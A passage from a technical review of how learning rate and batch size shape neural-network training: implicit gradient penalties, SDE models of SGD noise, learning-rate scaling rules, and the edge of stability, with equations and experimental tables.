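With the ordinary loss, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy. With the penalty at μ = 2⁻⁶, test and training accuracy both peaked at a learning rate of 2⁻⁸, so raising the learning rate further no longer helped the network generalize. At a fixed learning rate, different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy when μ/B was the same, as the formula predicts.

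The match was less exact for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST. The best learning rate was 2⁻⁵, but the best penalty strength was 2⁻², eight times larger. A penalty of 2⁻⁴ gave about the same accuracy as the best learning rate, and a penalty of 2⁻² gave higher accuracy. The added penalty can therefore replace a large learning rate, but its best strength is not always the one expected from the theory.

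In another experiment, Smith and colleagues separated the effect of step length from that of noise by taking n short steps on each batch before moving to the next. Together these steps move the weights about as far, and about as randomly, as one step n times as long, but the penalty depends on the length of each short step. A larger Wide-ResNet reached 93.5% test accuracy with ordinary SGD and 88.8% with n = 16, although the n = 16 run made 16 times as many updates. With larger n, training became unstable at shorter steps, which limited the penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, test accuracy depended on the length of the short steps, whatever the value of n.

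Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derived the same penalty for a single batch and extended it to learning rates that differ between parameters. They also found a term in η² that favors flatter solutions. When they cut the learning rate while training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the gradients grew, as expected if the penalty had weakened. However, a smaller learning rate also raises the stability threshold 2/η, so the result does not show whether the weaker penalty or the higher threshold caused the growth.

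### From the weights to the function

A penalty on the loss gradient does not always make the learned function simpler, because it can change the weights without changing the function. In the model f(x) = abx, every minimum gives the same function. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case, in which two weights with product 1 reproduce the input and the training labels contain random noise. When the product is 1, the average squared gradient is 4(w₁² + 1/w₁²), which is 8 at w₁ = 1 and 17 at w₁ = 2. In the paper's experiments, SGD quickly reached the curve of minima and then drifted along it to w₁ = 1 or w₁ = −1. The noisy labels kept the gradients of individual examples nonzero, so the penalty kept acting after the average loss had reached its minimum.

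Arditi and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on how the network represents the function. In a larger linear network, the trainable weights shrank to zero only when they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices. They did not prove that SGD converges to the solutions with the lowest penalty, and their predictions were less accurate when the inputs and the label noise varied along different directions.

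To see when the penalty affects the function, Dherin and colleagues expanded it for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. For an input x, let $\epsilon_i(x)$ be the predicted probability of label i minus its target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss on x is then the sum of the gradients of the scores $f_i(x)$, each multiplied by $\epsilon_i(x)$. On a batch S of B examples, the penalty becomes

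$$\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L_S\rVert^2 = \frac{\eta}{4B}\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x \in S}\sum_i \epsilon_i(x)^2\,\lVert\nabla_\theta f_i(x)\rVert^2\right) + \frac{\eta}{4}A + \frac{\eta}{4}C.$$

A measures how much the gradients of different labels' terms align for a single example, and C measures how much the loss gradients of different examples align. If A and C are small or positive, the penalty can be small only if the score gradients are small, at least where the network still makes errors. If they are negative, they can cancel the rest of the penalty even when the score gradients are large.

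The penalty also weakens during training as the errors shrink. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the factor ε² for that label is 0.01. At a probability of 0.99, it is 0.0001. The penalty therefore acts mainly early in training and on examples that the network still fits poorly.

These gradients are slopes with respect to the parameters, whereas geometric complexity uses slopes with respect to the input. Dherin and colleagues connected the two with what they called the transfer theorem. For a network of l fully connected layers,

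$$\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert_F^2 \le \frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert_F^2}{T_1^2 + \dots + T_l^2}, \qquad T_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\min(d,k)}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1+\lVert h_{i-1}(x)\rVert^2}}{\sigma_{\max}(W_i)\,\sigma_{\max}(\nabla_x h_{i-1}(x))}.$$

Here d is the number of inputs, k the number of scores, W_i the weight matrix of layer i, and h_{i−1}(x) the output of the layer before it, with h₀(x) = x. σ_max is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The proof uses the fact that a small change to the input has the same effect on the scores as a suitable small change to the weights or biases of any one layer, so if the scores respond strongly to the input, they must also respond to the parameters.

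The bound does not guarantee that the penalty makes the function less sensitive. For the one-layer model f(x) = wx + b, the parameter gradient is (x, 1), which does not depend on w, and T₁² is (1 + x²)/w², so the theorem gives only w² ≤ w². In deeper networks, Dherin and colleagues expect the penalty to push the input gradients down if the sum of the T_i² shrinks more slowly during training than the parameter gradient, but they did not prove that this happens in general.

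They also tested the connection directly by adding the batch-gradient penalty to the loss of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Geometric complexity fell as they strengthened the penalty. The proof does not cover ResNet18, which is mostly convolutional, but the experiment suggests that the penalty can affect the function it learns too.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The modified loss is the start of a series in powers of ηλ. On the quadratic valley, Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, worked out the whole series. A gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so a flow that matches it must have the exponent

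$$\log(1-\eta\lambda) = -\left(\eta\lambda + \frac{(\eta\lambda)^2}{2} + \frac{(\eta\lambda)^3}{3} + \dots\right).$$

The first term gives ordinary gradient flow, and the first two together give the modified loss. The series diverges once ηλ reaches 1. When ηλ exceeds 1, gradient descent jumps across the minimum at every step, but a flow with any finite number of these terms still approaches it smoothly from one side.

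| ηλ | Gradient descent, factor per step | Flow on L | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

At ηλ = 2.5, gradient descent diverges, but the modified loss predicts almost immediate convergence. The full formula still works above ηλ = 1, but its value is complex there because it contains the logarithm of a negative number. The imaginary part makes x change sign at each step, and the real part is positive above ηλ = 2, where gradient descent diverges. Rosca and colleagues used this formula to build a flow for neural networks. It followed gradient descent better than the other flows over short periods, but it is not always the gradient flow of a loss, so a hidden penalty cannot always describe it. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent (2025)* reports a similar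 limit for gradient descent with momentum, where higher-order corrections are generally not the gradient of any loss.

Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch training typically drives the sharpness to about 2/η, which makes ηλ about 2 in the sharpest direction. The modified loss can therefore describe only the earlier part of training and the directions with lower curvature.

The shuffled version has a stricter requirement because it treats a whole epoch as one long step, so ηN/B must be small. In Smith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the best learning rate was 2⁻⁶ with a batch size of 32, so ηN/B was about 24. They acknowledged that the approximation is extreme. The added penalty worked well even though the derivation does not cover this setting, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the penalty than the derivation is.

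Later models for large learning rates describe the oscillation itself. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) follow the midpoint between two successive steps and the distance between them, both of which can change smoothly while the weights jump back and forth. They apply backward error analysis to the midpoint and recover the stability threshold 2/η. In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) uses separate equations for the center, direction and size of the oscillation. In *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), adding the correction from backward error analysis to the midpoint's motion brought no noticeable improvement.

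## Gradient noise: the ratio of learning rate to batch size

With small shuffled batches, the hidden penalty is roughly proportional to η/B. The same ratio appears in a more widely used theory that treats SGD as a random path across the loss surface. That theory formalizes Keskar and colleagues' suggestion that noise moves the weights out of narrow valleys and into wide ones.

### SGD as a random path

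The error of a batch gradient has mean zero and a covariance of about C(θ)/B. If the batch is not too small, the error is also close to Gaussian (bell-shaped), because it averages the errors of many examples. One step of SGD is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t) + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise with covariance C(θ_t).

As in gradient flow, let each step take a time η, so that a period T contains T/η steps. Suppose the period is short enough that the gradient and C barely change. The gradient then moves the weights by (T/η) × η∇L = T∇L in total. The variances of independent errors add, so the noise contributes a variance of (T/η) × (η²/B)C = T(η/B)C. The learning rate drops out of the first total and appears in the second only as η/B. A stochastic differential equation, which describes a path with a fresh random push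 at every instant, gives the same two totals:

$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;C(\theta)^{1/2}\,dW.$$

Here W is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a time t is Gaussian with variance t. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) used this equation in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* to argue that the ratio of learning rate to batch size largely determines how SGD behaves. Apart from its effect on this ratio, η only sets how coarsely SGD follows the continuous path.

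In the same year, Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the noise scale

$$g = \eta\left(\frac{N}{B} - 1\right) \approx \frac{\eta N}{B}.$$

The factor N appears because the objective is the sum of the losses instead of their average. The −1 corrects for the finite size of the dataset. With momentum, which adds a fraction m of the previous update to each new one, the noise scale becomes ηN/(B(1 − m)).

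### The linear scaling rule

If only the ratio matters, a programmer who multiplies the batch size by κ should also multiply the learning rate by κ and train for the same number of epochs, which is called the linear scaling rule. For example, η = 0.1 at B = 128 and η = 0.8 at B = 1,024 have the same ratio. Eight steps with the first setting use as many examples as one step with the second. They also move the weights about as far along the gradient and add about the same noise variance, provided the gradient and its noise change little over the eight steps.

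| | 8 steps, η = 0.1, B = 128 | 1 step, η = 0.8, B = 1,024 | 1 step, η = 0.283, B = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples used | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Movement for a slope of 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.283 |
| Noise variance if C = 1 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 | 0.000078 |

The last column uses a square-root rule that Hoffer and colleagues proposed for SGD, which multiplies the learning rate by √8 instead of 8. This keeps the noise per step the same, but training takes an eighth as many steps, so the total noise falls eightfold.

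The rule is useful because many machines can share the work of a large batch. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, cite a run by Goyal and colleagues that trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour with η = 3.2 and B = 8,192, reaching 76.3% accuracy. Smith and colleagues applied the same idea to the learning-rate schedule. Programmers usually lower the learning rate in stages, which also lowers the noise. If the noise is what matters, raising the batch size by the same factor instead should work just as well.

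They tested this with a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. All four schedules divided the noise scale by five at each of three points in training and ran for the same number of epochs.

| Schedule | Starting η | Starting B | Momentum | Updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower η | 0.1 | 128 | 0.9 | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
| Raise B | 0.1 | 128 | 0.9 | about 29,000 | 94.4% |
| Raise B, larger starting η | 0.5 | 640 | 0.9 | under 6,500 | 94.5% |
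| Raise B, larger starting η and momentum | 0.5 | 3,200 | 0.98 | under 2,500 | 93.3% |

Smith, Kindermans and colleagues capped the batch size at 5,120, about a tenth of the data, and lowered the learning rate once they reached that cap. The first three schedules gave nearly the same accuracy, although the third made less than a tenth as many updates as the first. The method also trained ResNet-50 to 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet in under 30 minutes. These results support the ratio as a guide to accuracy, but they did not measure the decision boundary.

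The rule has limits. In *Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) started from η = 0.1 and B = 50 and multiplied both by the same factor. As the factor grew, validation accuracy stayed nearly constant at first, then fell. With less training data, it fell at a smaller factor.

| Factor | η | B | Accuracy, 12,000 training images | Accuracy, 45,000 training images |
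|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 83.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 250 | 82.5% | 90.3% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 450 | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| 13 | 1.3 | 650 | 69.3% | 89.1% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 750 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

At a factor of 13, the runs on the smaller dataset varied by about eight percentage points. At a factor of 15, at least one run diverged on each dataset.

### Why more noise might favor wider minima

The simplest version of the argument assumes that the noise is the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions, so that C is a constant σ² times the identity matrix. The equation then describes a particle jostled by heat. After a long time, the probability of finding the weights at θ settles into the Boltzmann distribution,

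$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B},$$

where T now stands for the temperature. The probability of a whole valley depends on its depth and its width. In one dimension, a valley with minimum loss L₀ and curvature λ has a probability proportional to $e^{-L_0/T}/\sqrt{\lambda}$.

A wide valley of curvature 1 is 10·e^(−0.01/T) times as probable as a narrow valley of curvature 100 whose bottom is 0.01 lower.

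| Temperature T | Probability of the wide valley relative to the narrow one |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 |

With little noise, the weights almost always end up in the deeper, narrow valley. With more noise, they usually end up in the wide one. But if the two valleys are equally deep, the wide one is ten times as probable at every noise level. The amount of noise changes the odds only when narrow minima have a lower loss than wide ones.

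Too much noise also keeps the weights from reaching any low point, so Smith and Le predicted an optimal batch size proportional to both the learning rate and the number of training examples. They found such an optimum in a small ReLU network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, and it grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. In a separate experiment, the optimum grew with the size of the training set, and the growth was proportional once the set exceeded about 20,000 images. However, a penalty on large weights considerably reduced the advantage of small batches over the full batch.

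The 2018 paper by Jastrzębski and colleagues makes a different assumption, that near a minimum with zero loss the noise covariance equals the Hessian. The noise is then strongest in the most sharply curved directions. It cancels the effect of the curvature exactly, so the weights spread out with the same variance, η/(2B), in every direction. Averaging the quadratic loss over this spread gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

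where Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. At η = 0.1 and B = 128, an average loss of 0.01 corresponds to a trace of 51.2. At η = 0.8 and the same batch size, it corresponds to a trace of 6.4. If two runs end with the same average loss, the one with the larger ratio must therefore be in a wider minimum.

The formula does not explain why the two runs would have the same loss. A run with eight times the ratio could instead sit in the same minimum with eight times the loss. The assumptions also conflict, because the noise vanishes at a minimum with zero loss, where the Hessian can still be nonzero. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, compared such formulas numerically and found that the simple relation may not hold beyond its special case. Their results agreed with a more general relation that treats the Hessian and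 the noise covariance as separate factors.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied SGD when the gradient noise can vanish. Deep linear networks multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear units between them, so their training is easier to analyze. When the labels contained no noise, SGD settled on the same single point for each feature as gradient flow. When the labels were noisy, the final distribution was approximately Boltzmann. The argument about wide valleys therefore applies more directly to networks that cannot fit every example exactly.

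### Testing the link between the ratio and flatness

Jastrzębski and colleagues found flatter minima at larger ratios of learning rate to batch size. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST for 200 epochs, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. As the ratio rose, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell and validation accuracy increased. Different learning rates and batch sizes with the same ratio gave similar accuracy.

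As with the region counts, training length is another possible cause. Time in the continuous equation is the learning rate times the number of updates, which equals η/B times the number of examples seen. At the same number of epochs, a run with ten times the η/B therefore trains for ten times as long by this measure.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) repeats the test with a sharpness measure meant to withstand the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues. The measure is curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each change in the weights alters the network's predicted probabilities. Rescaling the weights does not change the exact measure, but it somewhat changes the diagonal approximation used in the experiments.

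They trained a three-layer network on MNIST for 20 epochs and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30, with batches of 128.

| η | MNIST sharpness | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 sharpness | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 96.8% | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 98.1% | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 168 | 98.5% | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 97.7% | 95,287 | 60.9% |

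On MNIST, sharpness fell more than 400-fold between η = 0.001 and η = 0.05, then rose about 22-fold at η = 0.1, contrary to the predicted trend, although the network still reached 97.7% accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the continuous model breaks down at this learning rate. On CIFAR-10, sharpness kept falling, but accuracy peaked at η = 0.01 and then dropped by almost 20 percentage points, so the flattest solutions were not the most accurate. They attribute the drop to unstable training.

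Each row comes from a single random seed, so the exact numbers are unreliable. At η = 0.01 and B = 128 on MNIST, the average over three seeds was 12,285, compared with 7,629 in the table. In a comparison of batch sizes at η = 0.01, with three seeds per setting, going from 32 to 512 examples raised sharpness about 185-fold on MNIST and sixfold on CIFAR-10, whereas Ahmed and colleagues predicted 16-fold on both. CIFAR-10 accuracy was highest at the middle batch size, 128.

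Much of the MNIST result may reflect the length of training. In one run with batches of 32 and a fixed learning rate, sharpness fell from 15,232 after five epochs to 190 after twenty. The theory is also weaker than the prediction suggests, because the paper's formula for the probability of being in a valley does not depend on η or B when the valleys are equally deep. Its proof of the Boltzmann distribution also holds only if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

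Comparisons with equal numbers of updates give better evidence that noise itself matters. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) tuned the settings carefully and found that small or moderately large batches could clearly beat very large ones on test data after the same number of updates, even when the very large batches reached a lower training loss.

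### When the continuous model is valid

*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the equation approximates SGD when the learning rate is small enough, in the sense that averages over many runs of SGD match averages over many continuous paths. But the proof does not establish whether a learning rate of 0.8 is small enough.

Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a practical test. They replaced each step by l steps with a learning rate of η/l. Shorter steps alone would reduce the noise, so they restored it by combining the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ of two independent batches:

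$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\,g_1 + \frac{1-\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\,g_2.$$

The two weights add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares add up to l, so the variance is l times larger. Over l steps of size η/l, the total noise variance is l × (η/l)² × l = η² times that of one batch gradient, the same as in one ordinary step. As l grows, the procedure approaches the continuous path. If it performs like ordinary SGD, the continuous model describes that training run well.

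They tested it on a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. At B = 128 and η = 0.8, accuracy followed the same curve for every l up to 32. At B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, which gives the same ratio η/B, the curves for large l settled on a different path from SGD's, so the model of SGD had failed.

The reason is that a step also contains the gradient itself, whose square the continuous model neglects. Multiplying η and B by κ multiplies the noise variance of one step, η²C/B, by κ, but it multiplies the squared movement along the gradient, η²‖∇L‖², by κ². With a large enough κ, the gradient dominates the noise. For networks with normalization layers and weight decay, Li, Malladi and Arora proved that the scaling rule must fail in a specific sense once

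$$\kappa > C_0^2\left(1 + \frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{squared gradient norm}}\right).$$

They measured both quantities at the original batch size, after training had reached a plateau. The constant C₀ sets how far the two runs may differ in weight norm, gradient norm and noise, and C₀ = √2 worked well in their experiments. With that value, if the noise variance at B = 128 is four times the squared gradient norm, the limit is κ = 10, or B = 1,280. The linear rule should fail above this limit, but it is not guaranteed to work below it. The rule can also work when the continuous model fails, so successful scaling does not prove that the model is correct.

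*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) adds that more than one continuous equation can describe the same algorithm, some more realistically than others. A programmer who derives a scaling rule from a less realistic equation can be misled.

### What kind of noise matters

Replacing batch noise with Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions does not reproduce SGD. Batch noise vanishes where the network fits every example, but the Gaussian noise keeps pushing the weights there. In a linear model, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so batch noise never moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to every training input. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) therefore requires a continuous model to match the shape of the noise as well as its size. In deep linear networks, Corlouer and colleagues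 found that noise that varied with the weights matched SGD better than constant, uniform noise.

The Gaussian assumption, however, seems harmless. Li, Malladi and Arora added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as batch noise, recomputed at every step, to full-batch gradient descent on CIFAR-10. This reached 89.3% test accuracy, compared with 89.4% for SGD with batches of 125 and 75.5% for gradient descent without noise. All three runs used the same learning rate and number of updates, so the extra 14 points came from the noise. Tuning the learning rate for full-batch training might have narrowed the gap.

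### Why Adam follows a square-root rule

Adam divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of its typical size. This changes how the noise depends on batch size. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, explain the effect with a loss that has a constant slope ḡ. If the noise is much larger than the slope, the typical size of the batch gradient is about σ/√B, where σ is the noise in one example's gradient. Dividing by it turns the update into about η√B·g/σ. After k steps, the totals are

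$$\text{movement} \approx \frac{k\eta\sqrt{B}}{\sigma}\,\bar g, \qquad \text{noise variance} \approx k\eta^2.$$

With a batch κ times as large, the same number of examples gives k/κ steps. Keeping the noise variance the same then requires a learning rate √κ times as large, which also keeps the movement the same. For example, increasing the batch size from B = 256 to B = 1,024 requires doubling the learning rate, from 0.001 to 0.002. The linear rule would raise it to 0.004 and make the noise variance four times as large.

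The full rule also multiplies Adam's 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ and divides the small constant ε by √κ. The first two quantities set how quickly Adam's running averages forget old gradients. Malladi and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with batches from 256 to 8,192, and accuracy differed by at most three percentage points. In larger experiments, the gap was at most 1.5 points for image models. The derivation fails once the batch is so large that the slope outweighs the noise, because Adam then divides by the slope. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) finds a family of possible rules, with the square-root rule at one end.

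### Scaling rules in 2026

Researchers still use both the equation and the rules. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) writes the noise intensity of SGD as η/B. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) uses the square-root rule when varying the batch size of language models, and also multiplies weight decay by √κ. But recent work suggests that no single rule holds everywhere. In *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026), the effective learning rate grows at most in proportion to the batch size, and does so only within a limited range, after which it grows more slowly.

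*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) tested 216 scaling rules on a language model and 648 on an image classifier. The experiments used Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, and Adam for the other parameters. The continuous model predicted a linear rule for Muon, while a bound on Muon's convergence rate predicted a square-root rule. On the language model, both rules did worse than leaving the settings unchanged once batches reached a million tokens. The best rule there kept the learning rate fixed and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. On the image classifier, the square-root rule did nearly as well as retuning every setting.

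They explain the disagreement with a quadratic loss whose curvature and noise differ between directions. Where curvature is low relative to noise, the best learning rate grows roughly as √B. As the ratio of curvature to noise rises, the growth approaches linear in B, so no single learning rate can be best for all directions. To test this, they increased a language model's batch size 16-fold partway through training, which led to a higher loss than in a run that kept the small batch. Using small-batch updates in only the sharpest 768 of about 85 million directions removed between 35% and 59.5% of this difference over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the difference by at most 3%.

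## The edge of stability: how the learning rate limits curvature

Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, so the theories based on η/B do not explain how the learning rate could affect its result. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and Cohen and colleagues measured how its sharpness changes during training.

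### Training at the threshold

Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In one run they chose a learning rate of 2/600, small enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. With squared loss, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until the network fitted 99% of the images. They called this rise progressive sharpening.

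At η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to the threshold of 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, and each swing was larger than the last, as on a quadratic loss. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, but after about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss the weights would have diverged, but here the loss came back down and kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at about 200.

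To check that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they trained at η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

They found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, a Transformer trained on text, and three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. In one of these, a VGG network with batch normalization, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 when they trained it with an approximation of gradient flow. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout training would require a learning rate under 2/2,227.6, which would make training very slow.

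| VGG with batch normalization | Always below the threshold | At the edge of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | under 0.0009 | 0.16 |
| Threshold 2/η | over 2,227.6 | 12.5 |
| Steps to finish training | at least 16,622 | 329 |

Adjusting the learning rate to the current sharpness λ did not help either. Setting η = 1/λ guarantees that the loss falls at every step, but training was slower than with a fixed learning rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness.

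Momentum changes the threshold at which the sharpness stops rising. In the standard form, where each update keeps a fraction m of the previous one, the threshold is (2 + 2m)/η, which is 3.8/η at m = 0.9. With small batches, the sharpness settles below 2/η, as *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) describes.

### Why the sharpness rises

Researchers do not fully understand progressive sharpening. Cohen and colleagues found that it was weaker in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that theorists have proved it for deep linear networks but have not explained it quantitatively in realistic nonlinear ones.

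The shape of the cross-entropy loss may partly explain why sharpness rises when training classifiers. With two labels, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. This curvature is 0.25 when the scores tie and about 0.007 when one label leads by 5, so sharpness tends to rise when scores move toward a tie. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that this happens in a small network trained on data that no linear boundary can separate. From certain starting weights, the scores of some examples move toward a tie, and the sharpness rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η. The formula also explains an exception that Cohen and colleagues observed late in training with cross-entropy, when the network becomes confident about its training examples, p approaches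 1, and the sharpness falls.

This cannot be the whole cause, because sharpness also rises when training with squared loss, whose curvature with respect to the score is constant. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) proposes another cause, imbalance in the label noise, which drives the sharpness up in a deep linear network that can be solved exactly. The solution holds only for fairly small learning rates and does not explain why the sharpness stops at 2/η.

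*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) treats progressive sharpening as a property of the loss surface that appears only if the learning rate is small enough. When the learning rate was so large that the sharpness settled below its initial value, progressive sharpening did not occur.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, approaches the question from the size of the steps. Let $d_t$ be the step that gradient descent takes at time t, and let $r_t$ be a weighted average of the curvature along that step. For any smooth loss,

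$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) = -\frac{\lVert d_t\rVert^2}{2\eta}\,(2 - \eta r_t).$$

The loss falls when $r_t$ is below 2/η and rises when it is above. Adding up K steps gives the average curvature, weighted by squared step length:

$$\bar r = \frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{2\,(L(\theta_0) - L(\theta_K))}{\sum_t \lVert d_t\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose that η = 0.1 and the loss has fallen by 2 in total. If the squared step lengths add up to 0.4, the average curvature is 20 − 10 = 10. If they add up to 40, it is 20 − 0.1 = 19.9. The loss can only fall by a limited amount, so if the weights keep moving and this sum grows without limit, the average must approach 2/η, which is 20 here.

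The equation explains why the threshold is 2/η, but not why a network's sharpness rises to it. Weights that settle at a minimum stop moving, so the sum stays finite and the average can remain well below 2/η. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) makes a similar point about a closely related measure of curvature, which must rise to 2/η and then oscillate around it "almost by definition" if the loss first falls and then oscillates while the gradient stays nonzero. Litman's result also does not predict how long training stays near the threshold or how fast the loss falls there.

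### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the oscillation itself stops the sharpness from rising past 2/η.

A valley that narrows as it descends illustrates the mechanism. Let x be the position across the valley and z the position along it, with the loss

$$L(x, z) = \tfrac{1}{2} z x^2 - 2z.$$

The curvature across the valley is z, so the valley is narrower where z is larger. The term −2z makes the floor slope down toward the narrow end, which is progressive sharpening in its simplest form. With η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives

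$$x_{t+1} = (1 - 0.1 z_t)\,x_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + 0.2 - 0.05\,x_t^2.$$

The stability threshold is 20. The table below shows gradient descent starting from x = 0.707 and z = 20. It lists the absolute value of x because x changes sign at every step.

| Step | Size of x | Curvature z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 21.0 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 21.5 |
| 19 | 4.4 | 19.3 |
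| 24 | 1.5 | 17.3 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 18.2 |
| 39 | 0.1 | 20.0 |

Damian and colleagues divide the cycle into four stages. In the first, the oscillation is small and the curvature rises by almost 0.2 per step. In the second, the curvature is above the threshold, so each swing across the valley is larger than the last. In the third, the size of x exceeds 2, so 0.05x² is greater than 0.2 and the swings push the weights back toward the wide end. In the fourth, the curvature has fallen below 20, so the swings shrink until the curvature can rise again.

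The push toward the wide end of the valley depends on x², so it has the same direction on both walls and adds up over many steps. The push across the valley depends on x and reverses at every step, so it largely cancels out.

The same thing happens in a neural network when the weights oscillate along the top Hessian eigenvector u. Write S(θ) for the sharpness, and let θ* be a reference point where it equals 2/η. If the weights lie a distance x from θ* along u, the gradient there is approximately

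$$\nabla L(\theta^* + xu) \approx \nabla L(\theta^*) + \frac{2}{\eta}\,x\,u + \frac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\theta^*).$$

The last term comes from the third derivative of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. It is proportional to the gradient of the sharpness, so each gradient descent step also moves the weights in the direction that lowers the sharpness. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then

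$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \frac{\beta}{2}x_t^2\right).$$

Here α = −∇L·∇S is the rate of progressive sharpening and β = ‖∇S‖² is the strength of the opposing force. The two forces balance when the size of x is √(2α/β). In the valley example, α is 2 and β is 1, so this size is 2.

Damian and colleagues point out that a continuous version of these equations is equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. Excess sharpness makes the oscillation grow, and a large oscillation reduces the sharpness. The continuous version repeats the same cycle indefinitely, but in the valley example, which takes fairly long steps, the next cycle is wider.

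### The average path and the central flow

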